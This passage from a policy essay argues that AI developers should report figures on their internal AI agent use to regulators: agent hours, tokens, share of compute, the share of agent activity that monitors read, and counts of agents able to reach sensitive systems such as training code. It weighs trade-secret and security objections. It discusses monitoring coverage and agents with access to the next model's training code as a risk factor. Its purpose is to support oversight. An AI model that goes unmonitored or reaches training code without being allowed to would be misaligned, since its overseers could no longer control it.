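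The best reason to report such figures is that they would help outsiders interpret other safety information. If outsiders knew the number of sessions, they could turn a list of incidents into a rough failure rate and tell whether a change in the number of incidents came from the agents' reliability or from how many agents were running. Governments could also see whether a developer's oversight is growing as fast as its use of agents, and notice a sudden shift of chips from serving customers to internal research.

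Companies have a legitimate worry about trade secrets. If a developer disclosed both how many agents it runs and how many chips they occupy, competitors could work out the number of agents per chip and use it to estimate how large its newest model is and how efficiently the company runs it. This is a good reason not to publish both numbers exactly, but developers could still publish the agents' share of computing power in broad bands. They could give the exact numbers to a regulator in confidence, as they already do with California's risk summaries.

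The security objection is weaker for total agent counts, because knowing that a company runs 50,000 agents hardly helps anyone attack it. A public list of which agents lack monitoring, or which can reach the training code, would help an attacker far more, so that information should stay confidential.

Critics are largely right that the number of agents is a poor proxy for risk. Ten agents that can change the next model's training code may be more dangerous than 100,000 that fix bugs in isolated sandboxes. The count is also easy to distort, because a company could report either all the agents it has open or the much smaller number generating text at any moment. A legal limit on the number of agents might simply encourage developers to run fewer, faster ones.

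These problems are a reason to report several figures together. A useful set would be the hours agents ran, the tokens they wrote, their share of the company's computing power, the share of their activity that monitors read, and the number of agents with access to especially sensitive systems. The totals should cover every model in internal use. In August, a report on Astra alone would have shown a fall of more than half, even though the total work done by agents hardly changed.

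Reports would also have to be frequent. The value of agent use by OpenAI's researchers was recently doubling about every month. At that pace, it would grow eightfold between quarterly reports and about 4,000-fold between annual ones, though a shortage of chips would stop it long before then. It might be better to require a new report whenever the agents' share of computing power doubles, so that a regulator learns of a rapid expansion while it is still happening.
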